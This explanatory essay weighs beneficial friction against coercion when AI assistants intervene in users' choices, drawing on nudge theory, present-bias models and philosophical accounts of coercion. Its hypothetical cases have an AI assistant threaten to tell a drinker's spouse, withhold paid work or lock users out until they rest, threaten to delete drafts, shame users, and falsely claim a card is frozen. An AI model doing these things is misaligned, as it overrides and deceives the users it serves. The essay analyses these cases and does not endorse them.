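# Beneficial Friction and Coercion When AI Systems Intervene in User Behaviour

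## What friction is and why anyone would want it

In the design of software and everyday things, friction is any time, effort, attention or discomfort that a design adds to an action. A confirmation box that appears before a file is permanently deleted is friction, and so is a form that takes an hour to fill in. Software companies have mostly tried to remove friction, because people click, buy and stay more when nothing slows them down. Some designers now put it back on purpose, to give people time to notice that they may regret what they are about to do.

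AI systems widen the choice of means. An assistant that converses with its user, keeps a record of earlier conversations and pays with the user's card can advise, stall, argue or decline, where an older interface could only show a box. It can also pester, trap and threaten. The debate about beneficial friction and coercion turns on when such an intervention helps people act on their own considered wishes, and when it overrides or exploits them. Five cases bring out the differences:

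- A companion chatbot, a program that offers conversation and company, suggests a break to someone who is still talking to it at 2 a.m.
- A shopping agent, which buys things on its user's behalf, holds an impulsive purchase for ten minutes before paying.
- A user who once set up a block on gambling sites asks an assistant to lift it.
- A subscriber who wants to cancel a service has to click through six screens to do it.
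- An assistant tells a user who drinks that it will inform the user's spouse unless the drinking stops.

The momentary choice is what a user wants or does at the point of action. The considered preference is what the same user, thinking calmly before or after, wants for that moment. The two may well differ in the cases of the late-night conversation, the purchase, the gambling and the drinking. The subscription case is different, because there is little reason to think that people who cancel want their subscription back the next day.

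### From information to refusal

Interventions run, roughly, from information at the mild end to refusal at the strong end:

| Intervention | What the user meets | What it takes to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A line showing the hours or money spent so far | Nothing |
| Warning | A message that the act may do harm | Reading it, or dismissing it |
| Delay | A wait before the act takes effect | Patience |
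| Required effort | Extra screens, a reason to type out | Work |
| Penalty | A fee, a lost deposit, an unwelcome disclosure | Bearing the loss |
| Lockout | An act that is impossible for a period | Nothing works until the period ends |
| Refusal | An assistant that will not carry out the request | Another route, if one exists |

The chatbot's suggestion at 2 a.m. is information, or at most a warning. The held purchase is a delay, and the six screens are required effort. The gambling block is a lockout that the user chose. When asked to lift it, the assistant could comply at once, comply after a day, or refuse. The threat to tell a spouse is a penalty.

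Circumstances can move an intervention a long way up or down this order. A ten-minute hold on concert tickets that sell out in five minutes is effectively a lockout. A refusal barely hinders a user who can reach the shop's own website with one tap, but it hinders them a great deal if the assistant controls the only account. The label therefore matters less than whether a determined user can get through. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, report a similar distinction made by the law professor Mark Lemley, between friction that only delays people so that they reflect, leaving a considered decision alone, and friction that serves a prohibition. A bar's age check is of the second kind, because it makes every customer show a card in order to keep some of them out.

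### One delay, three names

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that shifts behaviour without removing any option or making it much harder or more expensive to choose. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in a 2008 book. In *Nudge, not sludge*, Thaler (2018) gives the example of phone navigation, where the driver picks the destination and the app proposes a route, which the driver may ignore. The aim of a nudge is to help people make better choices "as judged by themselves".

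Sludge is friction that keeps people from something that would serve them. Sunstein (2020), in *Sludge Audits*, describes it as "excessive or unjustified frictions". Examples include rebates that require a posted form, visa websites that barely work, and television subscriptions that take one click to start and a long telephone call to end. Anseel, in *Behavioural economics*, describes trying to cancel a digital newspaper subscription and, after a dozen clicks, reaching three pages of questions about whether he really wanted to leave and why.

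Sunstein sorts designs by two separate questions, whether friction is low or high and whether the result is good or bad. He therefore rejects the view that nudges make things easy and sludge makes them hard. Automatic enrolment in an expensive overdraft scheme is low in friction and bad, while cooling-off periods and "are you sure?" prompts are high in friction and good. He classes these periods and prompts as nudges that promote deliberation.

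A ten-minute wait can be a nudge, sludge or simply friction, depending on whose ends it serves. If a shopping agent holds an impulsive order for ten minutes, and the user who still wants the item gets it at the same price, the wait is a nudge. If a streaming service makes people wait ten minutes to cancel, the wait is sludge. If a bank needs ten minutes to check a large transfer for fraud, the wait is simply friction that comes with doing business safely, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much fraud the check catches.

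There is some dispute over whether "whose end" should be judged by a design's intention or its effect. Thaler told Quartz that sludge has two features, "Friction and bad intentions". Sunstein's definition doesn't require bad intentions, and he allows that officials may produce sludge out of cluelessness. Effect seems the better test of an intervention, since a subscriber lost among six screens is no better off if an incompetent team built them in good faith. Intentions still matter for blame, and they are often the best evidence of what a design will do once its maker starts tuning it.

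Two critics would change the definition of sludge. Frolov (2026), in *Sludge, transaction benefits, and cognitive institutions*, wants "sludge" to be a neutral word, because the same hurdle often harms one party and benefits another, and may still be justified. Frolov is right about the uneven benefits, but "friction" is already a neutral word, and it is useful to keep a separate one for the bad kind. Newall (2022), in *What is sludge?*, thinks a definition limited to friction is too narrow, and gives a good example. Online gambling sites let customers limit their own deposits, and some offered a menu of suggested limits as high as £100,000 a month. When the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that tests such designs, replaced the menu with a blank box, the average limit fell by 40 per cent. The menu didn't obstruct anyone, but it worked against the people who used it. Harmful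 design without friction is better classed with dark patterns, but the finding is also relevant to the gambling block, because it shows that the design of a form partly determines the limits people set for themselves.

### What to ask about a speed bump

"Friction" covers so many things that comparing two instances requires a method. Frischmann and Benesch, who argue that American free-speech law leaves room for the state to require friction online, propose six parameters and apply them to the speed bump.

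The first parameter is the type of friction, meaning what causes the drag and what sort of burden it creates. A speed bump causes a little delay, some discomfort and some wear on the car. The second is the direct effect on the people who meet it. Drivers who expect a jolt slow down or take another street. The third is the architecture, the features that produce the effect, such as the bump's height, width and curve, its paint and the sign ahead of it. The fourth is purpose, which for most bumps is to improve safety and discourage through traffic on residential streets. The fifth is scope, or when the friction applies. A concrete bump works day and night, whereas a rubber one can be removed when the street changes. The last is governance. Someone has to decide which values count, where the bumps go and whether they have worked. In Pennsylvania that involves a traffic study, a local advisory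 committee and a later evaluation.

Frischmann and Benesch report that research in many countries has found that speed bumps reduce speeds and pedestrian injuries and deaths. But speed bumps also slow ambulances carrying patients, and they jolt cyclists who weren't speeding and owners of old cars with poor shock absorbers. They may also divert traffic to neighbouring streets.

Like a speed bump, a sobriety checkpoint interrupts traffic at one place on the road, but it scores quite differently because it brings every driver to a complete stop and requires each to show that they are fit to go on. Frischmann and Benesch place passwords closer to the checkpoint than to the speed bump, along with CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. Their most telling digital example is the iPhone's master switch for location tracking, which added friction only when users turned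 tracking off. That took a touch, a warning that every app would lose the service, and a second touch on red text, while turning tracking on took one touch of a green button. They describe the switch's governance as "Private. Apple decides." Apple has since added finer controls for each app.

The list is most useful for finding what a description leaves out. If we are told only that a system holds a purchase for ten minutes, we know that the type of friction is time and that the direct effect is that the user waits or gives up. We don't know from the description whether the user can skip the hold, or whether it applies to every order or only to those above a certain sum after midnight. Its purpose might be to reduce regretted purchases, or to use the ten minutes to show the user a rival product from a paying advertiser. The user, the developer or the shop might have set the rule. Most disagreements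 about whether such a hold is acceptable are about its purpose and governance.

The comparison with speed bumps is misleading in one respect, because speed bumps mainly protect people outside the car, while the friction in the five cases is mostly meant to protect the person who meets it. Protecting others is the easiest justification for obstructing someone, so the five cases need a different one.

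*The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper on social media co-written by Benesch, has a similar aim and proposes a multidimensional map of frictions. It uses "friction" only for design choices that intentionally slow users down, which would exclude unplanned hurdles.

### What friction can be good for

Frischmann and Benesch argue that friction gives people room to stop, deliberate and second-guess themselves, and that this is how they develop their own tastes and beliefs. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction*, arrange helpful friction along two axes. One runs from inhibiting action to stimulating it, and the other from serving a definite goal to opening up possibilities the person had not considered.

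Friction that inhibits behaviour to serve a goal is called "saving me from myself". Examples include waiting periods, timeouts, and the prompt on X, formerly Twitter, to read an article before sharing it. Other inhibiting friction widens attention by interrupting automatic behaviour, as when the writing tool Grammarly flags a gendered pronoun and the writer looks again. Friction can also stimulate behaviour to serve a goal. Tesla's driver assistance, for example, requires a hand on the wheel and sounds an alert if it detects none. The fourth kind is stimulating and open-ended, such as a slow supermarket checkout lane for customers who would like a chat.

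The held purchase and the 2 a.m. suggestion both fall under saving people from themselves. This purpose carries most of the risk of overreach, because someone has to decide which of a person's conflicting wishes should prevail. Chen and Schmidt's model does not settle that question. It is a classification scheme for designers, untested by experiment. Chen and Schmidt assume that the friction is positive, though they warn that more is not always better. They distinguish hard friction, such as physical and technical barriers, from soft friction, which works through attitudes and social norms. Hard friction invites evasion, as when Tesla drivers hung weights on the steering wheel, or wedged an orange into it, to imitate a hand. In 2023 such weights were still among Amazon's best-selling steering-wheel accessories.

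### Present bias

The standard economic explanation of why people need saving from themselves is present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to costs and benefits that fall now, so that plans change when the moment arrives. In its simplest form a person judges an option by

U = u(now) + β × (sum of later u)

where u is the benefit, or with a minus sign the cost, at each point in time, and β (beta) is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 1 there is no bias. With β = 0.5 everything later counts half as much as it would if it happened today. The formula ignores ordinary discounting, the steady loss of value with each further day of waiting, because ordinary discounting of the usual steady kind does not make people change their plans.

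O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example in *Doing It Now or Later*. A person has to do either seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. Asked on 1 February, almost everyone picks the seven hours, but when 1 April comes, most would rather put it off. Suppose an hour of work counts as 1 if it is done today and as β if it is done later, with β equal to 0.5. In February both dates are in the future, so the choice is between 3.5 and 4, and the person prefers the seven hours. On 1 April the seven hours count in full and the eight still count half, so the choice is between 7 and 4, and the person prefers to wait. Any β below seven-eighths produces this reversal, even though neither the work nor the person's information has changed.

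Laibson (2018) shows that present bias can reduce the amount of effort people make as well as delay it. Suppose an effort e has an immediate cost of ½e² and a later benefit of e. Someone planning ahead discounts both equally, because both are in the future, and plans e = 1. When the time comes, the same person discounts only the benefit, by a factor of β, so they maximise −½e² + βe and choose e = β. If β is 0.5, they do half the work they planned.

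In those examples, the downsides come first. Impulse buying, gambling and late-night chatbot use offer pleasure now and have downsides later, so the bias makes people act when they had planned to hold back.

### Four users and one hurdle

Suppose an act costs its user 10 tomorrow, β is 0.5, and a designer adds friction that costs 2 now to anyone who goes ahead. At the point of action the later cost of 10 weighs only 5, so without friction a user acts whenever the gain exceeds 5. With friction the gain has to exceed 7. Judged calmly the day before, when gain, friction and cost all lie in the future and β no longer tilts the comparison, the act is worth doing only if the gain exceeds 10. Consider four users who gain different amounts from it:

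| Gain from the act | Felt value at the moment, without and with friction | With friction, the user | Considered value of the outcome, without and with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1, −1 | stops | −4, 0 |
| 8 | +3, +1 | acts | −2, −4 |
| 11 | +6, +4 | acts | +1, −1 |
| 14 | +9, +7 | acts | +4, +2 |

The user who gains 6 stops and avoids a loss of 4. The user who gains 8 should stop too, but the friction is too weak to stop them, so they act and end up worse off than they would have been without it. The user who gains 11 would have come out slightly ahead by acting, but friction turns that into a loss. The user who gains 14 is right to act and only loses the 2 from friction. Friction therefore leaves everyone who continues worse off, whether or not they are making a mistake.

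Whether the hurdle is worthwhile depends on the mix of users. Stopping one user of the first kind prevents a loss of 4, which offsets the 2 that the hurdle takes from each of two users who go on. With one user of each kind, three go on and the total falls from −1 to −3, so this hurdle does more harm than good. Raising it to 4 would also stop the user who gains 8, but it would take 4 from each of the other two, and the total would still be −3. A lockout gives a total of 0, which is better than either hurdle, because nobody bears the burden of a hurdle and still goes on. But adding a second user who gains 14 would make leaving people alone better than a lockout, with a total of 3 rather than 0.

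These sums treat friction only as a burden that deters people, which is how a speed bump works on a driver who knows the street. But a speed bump barely inconveniences careful drivers, while a flat ten-minute wait delays careful users as much as anyone else. Friction may also make people think, which would improve the results considerably. Suppose a short pause takes only 0.5 from a user's gain but brings tomorrow's loss properly to mind, raising β to 0.9 for that one decision. The users who gain 6 and 8 both stop, while the other two go ahead and lose 0.5 each. Some evidence suggests interruption can do this. Frischmann and Benesch cite research on web browsers in which a change of colour on the screen could fail to protect people from a risky site, while warnings that interrupted them and required a choice did help. Other frictions seem to work more as a simple burden. After WhatsApp limited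 the forwarding of much-forwarded messages to one chat at a time, the company reported a 70 per cent drop in their spread. The limit applied whatever a message contained, so the drop presumably included some messages worth passing on.

Friction works best when only the people who want it get it. If the users who gain 6 and 8 ask the day before for a hurdle of 4, and the other two ask for nothing, the total is 5, the highest possible. People do ask for such restrictions. Newall recalls the Christmas club, a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals before Christmas, which savers used because they could not otherwise leave the money alone.

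But asking for a hurdle takes self-knowledge. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish sophisticated people, who foresee their own present bias, from naive ones, who expect to keep to their plans. A naive user who gains 6 expects to hold back unaided tomorrow and so sees no point in a hurdle. Sophistication alone doesn't solve the problem, and it can make it worse when the reward is immediate, because a person who expects to give in later has less reason to resist now.

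This kind of naivety is also hard to correct. Sunstein reports an experiment by Tasoff and Letzler in which people put their chance of sending in a rebate form within 30 days at about 80 per cent, but only 31 per cent did so. Telling them that fewer than a third of people in similar earlier groups had sent in the form did not change their forecasts. Removing a page that they had to print and sign raised the rate to about 54 per cent. People who misjudge themselves and small hurdles by that much will seldom ask for a hurdle of their own. Offering friction only on request would therefore miss many of them, while imposing it on everyone would again burden users who had good reason to go ahead.

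## What makes an intervention coercive

Philosophers use the word "coercive" narrowly, whereas people often call an app or an assistant coercive when they mean only that it went too far. Kiener's *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does, and separates two types. Physical coercion works on the body, as when someone pushes another person to the floor or locks them up. Volitional coercion works through the will. A robber who says "your money or your life" leaves the victim to hand over the wallet, but makes doing so the only way to stay alive.

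Most later work on coercion builds on or attacks the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". Since then, theorists have written mainly about volitional coercion, which works through a person's will, rather than physical coercion. Some writers object to this focus. J. R. Lucas had already called imprisonment "the paradigm form of coercion" in 1966, and writers on medical ethics have to consider patients whom doctors treat by force. Software doesn't fit neatly into either type. A lockout leaves the user nothing to decide, so it is more like a locked door than a robber's demand, but it doesn't touch the user's body either.

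Almost all theorists assume that the coercer is a person or a group. An AI assistant may be neither, but the company that sets its rules can use the assistant to threaten people, much as it could use a letter.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Most theorists think that threats coerce and offers don't. We can't distinguish them by their grammar, because anyone can reword an offer as a threat. For example, a travel agent "threatens" to withhold a holiday unless the customer pays. In both threats and offers, one person tells another that something will happen if and only if the other does a certain thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, we can distinguish them by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, the situation against which we judge whether a proposal makes someone worse off. When a robber demands money, the outcome the victim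 likes less is keeping her money and getting hurt. People who keep their money don't normally get hurt, so the robber's proposal is a threat. The outcome the travel agent's customer likes less is having no holiday, which is the situation the customer was already in, so the travel agent's proposal is an offer.

Nozick's analysis, slightly simplified, has six conditions. P coerces Q if and only if:

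- P aims to keep Q from doing A.
- P communicates a claim to Q.
- According to the claim, P will respond to A with some consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
- Q finds the claim credible.
- Q does not do A.
- Q holds back partly to make that consequence less likely.

In the case of the assistant that threatens to tell a drinker's spouse, A is drinking and the consequence is the disclosure. If the user believes the threat and stops, partly to keep the secret, all six conditions hold. If the user stops only because a doctor has just given them bad news, the last condition fails. If the user keeps drinking, the assistant has at most attempted coercion.

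Other theorists, including Grant Lamond, regard coercion as a technique that can fail like any other. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson (2008) points out that whether it succeeds may depend only on the target's mood. Treating coercion as a technique seems the better way to judge a product, because a company that sends the same ultimatum to a million users has done the same thing to all of them, whether or not they obey.

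Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events, which can mean either what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because the slave can avoid a beating he would otherwise get, but it is a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat him at all.

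When the baselines diverge, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the morally required course of events, so he faces a threat. In a companion case, a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now also demands a disagreeable task. The addict prefers the usual arrangement to the morally required one, which we may suppose includes no drugs, so he too faces a threat, measured against what usually happens. Michael Gorr asked why preferences should matter only when the baselines diverge. But if preferences settled every case, an electricity company would be threatening every customer who would rather not pay the bill.

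The choice of baseline is especially important for software, because a provider largely decides what normally happens to its users. Suppose a service has deleted some of each user's photos every month for years, and now proposes to spare the photos of anyone who watches an advertisement. This improves on the normal course of events, so by that baseline it is an offer. It is more sensible to say that the service is threatening its users, as we would if we used the moral baseline, but we can apply that baseline only if we already know what the service owes them.

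The course handout *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026) explains that Harry Frankfurt avoids the question of what is normal by comparing a proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. A shopkeeper who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than usual, but without him they would have had nothing from his shop, so he has merely made a poorer offer. Someone who refuses to help can still be making a threat if he has the other person "in his power". This requires that the person cannot readily get what they need elsewhere, that they need it to avoid a serious decline in their welfare, and that the price is unfair or improper. A robber would not have his victim in his power if she owned magic boots that could instantly carry her out of reach. A user with a backup copy and an account at a rival service is in a similar position, because they can readily get what they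 need elsewhere.

Frankfurt argues that a threat coerces only if it arouses a desire the victim cannot resist, such as one arising from a pathological terror of bee stings. On his view, people who hand over a wallet because it is the sensible thing to do act under duress but are not coerced. Few other theorists have accepted this requirement. Under it, a company would not count as coercing users who gave in after thinking the matter over.

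### Offers that trap people

Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, argues that some offers are coercive, and that we can identify them without a moral baseline. He imagines an island with two factories, where the jobs are far worse than on the mainland. The owner of one factory kidnaps a man, leaves him on the island's beach, and then offers him a job that will keep him from starving. The owner of the other factory finds the man there and makes the same offer. Both proposals are offers, since the man would rather work than starve, and both owners exploit him. Only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper prevents him from being on the mainland, which he would much prefer to either working in the factory or starving.

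The same reasoning applies to the slave, whose owner makes him a genuine offer but coerces him by preventing him from being free. It also distinguishes between two sellers who charge an outrageous price for penicillin. Zimmerman is inclined to call it coercion if the seller quietly bought up the whole supply. A seller who happens to own the only stock left after an accident destroyed the rest merely exploits his customers.

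The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fairly replies that the kidnapping is coercive and the job offer only profits from it. Whether or not the offer is itself coercive, the point about prevention applies well to digital services. A company that removes the export button and then offers to release people's files if they accept a nightly time limit resembles the kidnapper. A company whose rivals have all gone bankrupt resembles the other factory owner, because it may take advantage of its customers but didn't take away their alternatives.

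Joel Feinberg counted some offers as coercive even when the person making them did not cause the other person's need. In his example, a millionaire offers to pay for the treatment that will save a poor woman's child, but only if she sleeps with him. He did not cause her poverty or the child's illness, but her only alternative to complying is unacceptable. Feinberg judged coercion by how much the person dreads the alternatives and how much pressure they feel, rather than by comparing the offer with a baseline. This test has the odd results that someone with a horror of being patted on the back can be coerced by the threat of a pat, and that a sufficiently tempting offer can coerce anyone. The first result is less odd when the coercer knows the person well. An AI assistant with two years of recorded conversations could be used to exploit fears that a stranger would never guess.

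However we classify proposals, a trivial one shouldn't count. Zimmerman expresses the required pressure as a threshold:

u(comply, no sanction) − u(refuse, sanction) ≥ n

where u is the value of each outcome to the person and n is some positive amount. "Your money or your life" easily passes. "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" fails, since most people would rather have the tied laces than pay. About "your $199 or I'll throw ink on your $200 white blazer" he has no clear intuition, and he doubts that a precise value for n exists.

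### Rights or power?

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the most prominent defence of a moralised view, set two conditions for coercion. First, the proposer must threaten to leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, usually by violating a right. Second, the recipient must have no reasonable choice but to give in, so that they are morally entitled to do so. Kiener illustrates the second condition with two threats. A person whose flowers will be trampled unless they kill someone is not entitled to kill, but a person whose arm will be cut off unless they damage a car may well be entitled to damage it.

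The best argument for defining coercion partly in moral terms comes from a pair of cases in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (Garnett, 2018). In both, a customer urgently needs medicine. In the first, a private pharmacist asks $50 for it, a fair price that the customer can easily afford. In the second, a publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to dispense the same medicine for free, demands $50 for himself. Each pharmacist will hand over the medicine only for $50, and the customer has little choice but to pay. Yet only the second customer seems to have a claim to get the money back because of coercion, and the relevant difference seems to be that this customer had a right to the medicine.

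On the other side, Anderson (2008) compares an armed robber with a police officer who orders the robber to stop. Both threaten to shoot anyone who doesn't comply. If coercion must be wrongful, the officer does not coerce the robber, and a just state does not coerce anybody when it enforces its laws. That is hard to accept, since the power to coerce is part of the reason for watching states closely. Zimmerman adds that under a moralised definition, calling something coercive adds nothing to the case against it. People object to a wage bargain or a lockout because it is coercive, but under this definition they would first have to prove that it violates a right, which would already establish their objection.

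A non-moralised account must still distinguish coercion from the many other unwelcome conditions that people set for one another. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) does this by looking at power. A coercer builds up or draws on a large power advantage over someone and uses it to constrain what that person can do, either by stopping them or by threatening to. Force is the standard example because it can prevent nearly everything a person might try. The size of the penalty matters much less. A parking fine may be smaller than a private club's penalty, but the state can escalate until the driver pays, while the club's penalties work only on members who want to stay.

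Anderson also cares how the advantage arose. Finding someone in a hole they foolishly fell into is very different from digging the hole and pushing them in. Users of an assistant usually hand over their passwords and secrets willingly, which looks like the first case. But if a company spent years persuading people to keep everything in one place and then made it hard to move elsewhere, it is partly responsible for the advantage it has over them.

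This account does not need a baseline, but it leaves open how broad a constraint has to be, and Anderson concedes that it cannot settle by itself whether a victim remains responsible for what they did. Non-moralised views generally have difficulty with this question. To explain why a threat cancels a contract or excuses a crime, their defenders usually have to add a judgement about whether the threat was legitimate or the harm bad enough.

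Garnett thinks the moralised and non-moralised views describe different things. Coercion as a wrong is a matter of rights, and the moralised view is broadly correct about it. Coercion as something bad for a person is subjection to someone else's will, which can occur without any violation of rights. A drunk driver who gives up driving only to avoid a fair penalty is coerced in this second sense, even though the penalty doesn't violate his rights.

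Garnett gives three conditions for subjection through threats or rigged options. First, a person acts believing that this is the only way to avoid something seriously bad. Second, someone else has deliberately brought that about. Third, the second person's reasons are not simply the ones that move the first person to act. If I give you a painkiller so that your pain will stop, and you take it for the same reason, your will and mine agree. If I also want to test a new drug on you, and you don't share that aim, you serve my will in that respect.

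The third condition helps test claims that an intervention only helps people do what they really want. Suppose a company threatens to tell drinkers' spouses about their drinking, purely for the sake of the drinkers' health. A user who stops out of fear of their spouse's reaction is not acting on the company's reason, even if they wanted to be sober earlier that day. The user would be acting on that reason if their wish for better health would have been enough to make them stop without the threat.

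### Three questions about one threat

Mitchell Berman doubted that a single concept of coercion could serve every purpose. People may be asking whether someone interfered wrongfully, whether a person's consent is void, or whether a person deserves less blame, and the answers can differ. Kiener gives the example of a threat to break a person's window unless they kill someone. The threat is a wrongful interference, but it does almost nothing to excuse a killing. If the person were told to sign a contract instead, their consent might still be valid, since they could have found another way out or claimed compensation for the window.

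Much of the disagreement over failed threats disappears once we separate the question of whether a threat excuses what the victim did from the question of whether the person who made it interfered wrongfully. A threat can excuse the victim's act only if it worked, but making the threat can be wrongful even if the victim doesn't give in. Kimberly Ferzan thinks the same conditions apply to each question more or less strictly, whereas Berman thought that some conditions apply to one question and not to another.

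Suppose an AI assistant threatens to tell a drinker's spouse about the drinking unless the drinker shares their location around the clock. The threat may be wrongful, and it may make the drinker's permission to be tracked invalid. But if the drinker then steals from an employer to pay for a private clinic, the threat does very little to excuse the theft.

Berman's test for wrongful interference is whether it would be wrong to carry out the threat. The test fits many cases, but blackmail is a well-known difficulty for it. A witness may be free to report a crime, or even right to do so, and still do wrong by threatening to report it unless the criminal pays.

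### The accounts applied to four interventions

The table below applies three of the main accounts to particular interventions to show where they disagree. In the lockout case, the user never agreed to be locked out, and in the withheld help case, the user has already paid for the work.

| Intervention | Nozick's conditions | Wertheimer's test | Power to enforce (Anderson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop drinking or I tell your spouse" | Coercion, if the user gives in | Coercion, if the user has a right to confidentiality and cannot reasonably bear the disclosure | Doubtful, unless disclosure would wreck the user's life |
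| Lockout without agreement | No threat, so not coercion | No proposal to test | Coercion, if it closes off enough |
| No help until the user rests | Coercion, if the user gives in | Depends on the terms of service and on the alternatives | Only if the user cannot get help elsewhere |
| "Stop working or I delete your draft" | Coercion, if the user gives in | Coercion, if the draft is important enough | Depends on backups, remedies and the size of the loss |

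The threat to tell the user's spouse about the drinking seems the clearest case, and it counts as a threat under every baseline. Assistants don't normally report users to their families and ordinarily shouldn't, and the spouse would not have learned of the drinking from the assistant if it had not intervened. Surprisingly, Anderson treats blackmail over a secret of the victim's own making as less serious. He is more concerned about people whose secrets, such as their ancestry or homosexuality, are dangerous through no fault of their own. Alcohol dependence does not fit clearly into either category.

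The moralised verdict could change if the spouse had a strong claim to know, say because the user drives the children to school after drinking. The assistant would then be threatening to do something that may be permissible. Some theorists who hold moralised accounts still object to such threats when the threatened act has no proper connection with the demand. Telling the spouse has at least some connection with a demand that the user stop drinking, but it would be ordinary blackmail to threaten the same thing unless the user renewed a subscription, because the two are unconnected.

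The accounts differ most on lockouts. If an assistant shuts a user out of a game at midnight, nobody has proposed anything and the user has not chosen to comply, so theories about threats don't apply. Yet the user is less free to continue than someone who can still defy a threat. Lucas's definition of force fits this case better because it includes preventing people from doing what they want and could otherwise have done by themselves. Under Anderson's account, the extent of the block is crucial. Losing one game for a night constrains a user very little, but losing a phone that holds their bank card, train tickets and messages can prevent most of their daily activities. Anderson names exclusion from banking and payment services as a newer form of coercive power. If the assistant announces the lockout beforehand, as in "log off now or lose access for a week", the lockout is also a threat,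 so the theories about threats apply.

Suppose a user has paid an assistant's provider for a finished report, and the assistant withholds it until the user has slept for six hours. Compared with either the usual course of events or the contract, this looks like a threat. Frankfurt's baseline is less clear because it depends on what we subtract. Without the assistant there would be no report, but without the provider the user would still have the money. Zimmerman discusses a debtor who will repay a loan only if the lender does a chore for him. He counts this as coercive because the debtor keeps the lender from the situation the lender would prefer, and withholding the report is much like withholding the repayment. If the user knowingly bought a service that enforces rest breaks, they have little claim to the report before they sleep. The condition is only a nuisance if the user can easily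 switch to a competitor, but they may have no real choice if the report is due at dawn and all the source material is in the account.

Threatening to delete a user's saved work resembles an example that Anderson adapts from other writers, in which Smith demands $50 from Jones and threatens to smash his car with a sledgehammer. Anderson thinks that before calling this coercion, we should ask why Jones can't put the car in a garage, call the police or retaliate. A recent backup would protect the user's work as a garage would protect the car. A user with no backup and no quick remedy against the provider may well have to obey. If the assistant deletes the work without warning, it has destroyed property and perhaps made its next threat more believable, but it made no demand that the user could have met.

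All these accounts except Frankfurt's, which requires an irresistible desire, point to coercion when someone credibly announces that they will inflict a grave loss unless another person obeys, has no right to inflict it, and leaves that person no other way to avoid it. The accounts disagree when one of these features is missing. If there is no announcement, theories about threats don't apply. If the proposer has a right to inflict the loss, the moralised theories mostly don't count the act as coercive. If the other person can easily avoid the loss without obeying, most of the other theories don't either, although Nozick's conditions can still hold.

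### Exit costs and shame

A design stops being a nudge once ignoring it carries a heavy penalty for the user, and Zimmerman's threshold helps show how that can happen without any change in the wording. Suppose a companion app tells a heavy user to take a week off or lose the account, and that a week away would be a loss of 3 to the user. In the first month, the account is worth 1. Complying gives −3 and refusing gives −1, a difference of −2, so the user would rather lose the account. Two years later, the account holds the user's conversations and most of the company they have, and is worth 40. The difference is now 37, and most people in that position would obey the same message.

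An intervention becomes coercive when somebody uses the difficulty of leaving to pressure the user into complying. The case for calling this coercion is stronger if they made leaving harder themselves, for instance by blocking data exports. Increased difficulty of leaving isn't coercive by itself. A friendly suggestion to rest is still a suggestion, however attached the user has become, provided nothing happens to those who ignore it.

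Rights may be little help in identifying coercion. Garnett describes a couple in which one partner, who is much less in love, threatens to leave unless the other breaks with their religious community. Nobody has a right to another person's continued affection, so the threat is not coercive on a moralised account. But the partner who complies has, out of fear, given up a large part of their life to serve someone else's wishes. A companion app that threatens to withdraw could put its user in much the same position.

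An intervention can also deter people by making them feel bad about carrying on. Kiener reports a case from a 2015 paper by B. Caloia, in which researchers in El Paso put mirrors inside the front wall of shopping carts to make shoppers more aware of themselves and their weight while buying food. Caloia argues that the mirrors can shame obese shoppers, and that this shame is a considerable psychic cost that may make the influence coercive. Anyone who counts only money and time would class the mirrors as a nudge, because they don't change which foods are available or their prices.

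Caloia is right that a feeling can be a real burden, and the burden varies widely between people. A mirror that one shopper barely notices may lead another to stop using the shop. It is harder to defend calling this burden coercion. Feinberg's account comes closest to supporting that claim, because he measures pressure as the person feels it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes mere disapproval from coercion by stipulation, and Anderson lists discomfort and disapproval among the ways of swaying people rather than stopping them. The mirror also works poorly as a threat, because it stays in the cart whatever the shopper puts there.

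An assistant could shame a user for one specific choice. For example, it might say nothing when the user orders salad but comment on their willpower whenever they order a late-night pizza. The remarks would be a penalty, but a user who could mute them could easily defy it. If the assistant proposed to send the pizza orders to the user's friends, the shame would no longer depend on how well the user tolerated remarks in private, and the proposal would have the same structure as a threat to tell the user's spouse.

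### Justified coercion and other wrongs

Theorists disagree about whether coercion is wrong by definition, wrong unless something justifies it, or neutral until we know the purpose and circumstances. The second view is probably the most common. Most people accept that police may threaten violent criminals and that states may enforce taxes. A lockout that counts as coercion could therefore still be right, particularly if it protects someone other than the user. We can't settle whether protecting the user is enough by defining coercion, because that is a question about paternalism.

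Good intentions don't make coercion harmless. Anderson (2008) observes that people can find it demeaning to be forced to do what they could have chosen for its own sake, even by someone who has only their interests at heart. Giving in may not end the matter either, because a coercer, unlike a storm, can come back with another demand. If a company gets a user to stop drinking by threatening to reveal a secret, it still holds the secret afterwards and may use it to demand something else.

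Many interventions are wrong without being coercive. The factory owner who found the stranded man treated him badly but had not trapped him. An assistant that deletes a user's draft unprompted damages the user's property. An assistant might also stop a late-night purchase by falsely reporting that the bank has frozen the user's card. Garnett would count a sufficiently alarming lie as subjection to another's will, since it works by making people believe they have no choice. Anderson distinguishes fraudulent warnings from coercion and thinks they are usually less dangerous, because the deceived person can still investigate or ask for outside advice. Those options protect the user less when they would ask the same assistant.

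## Manipulation and dark patterns

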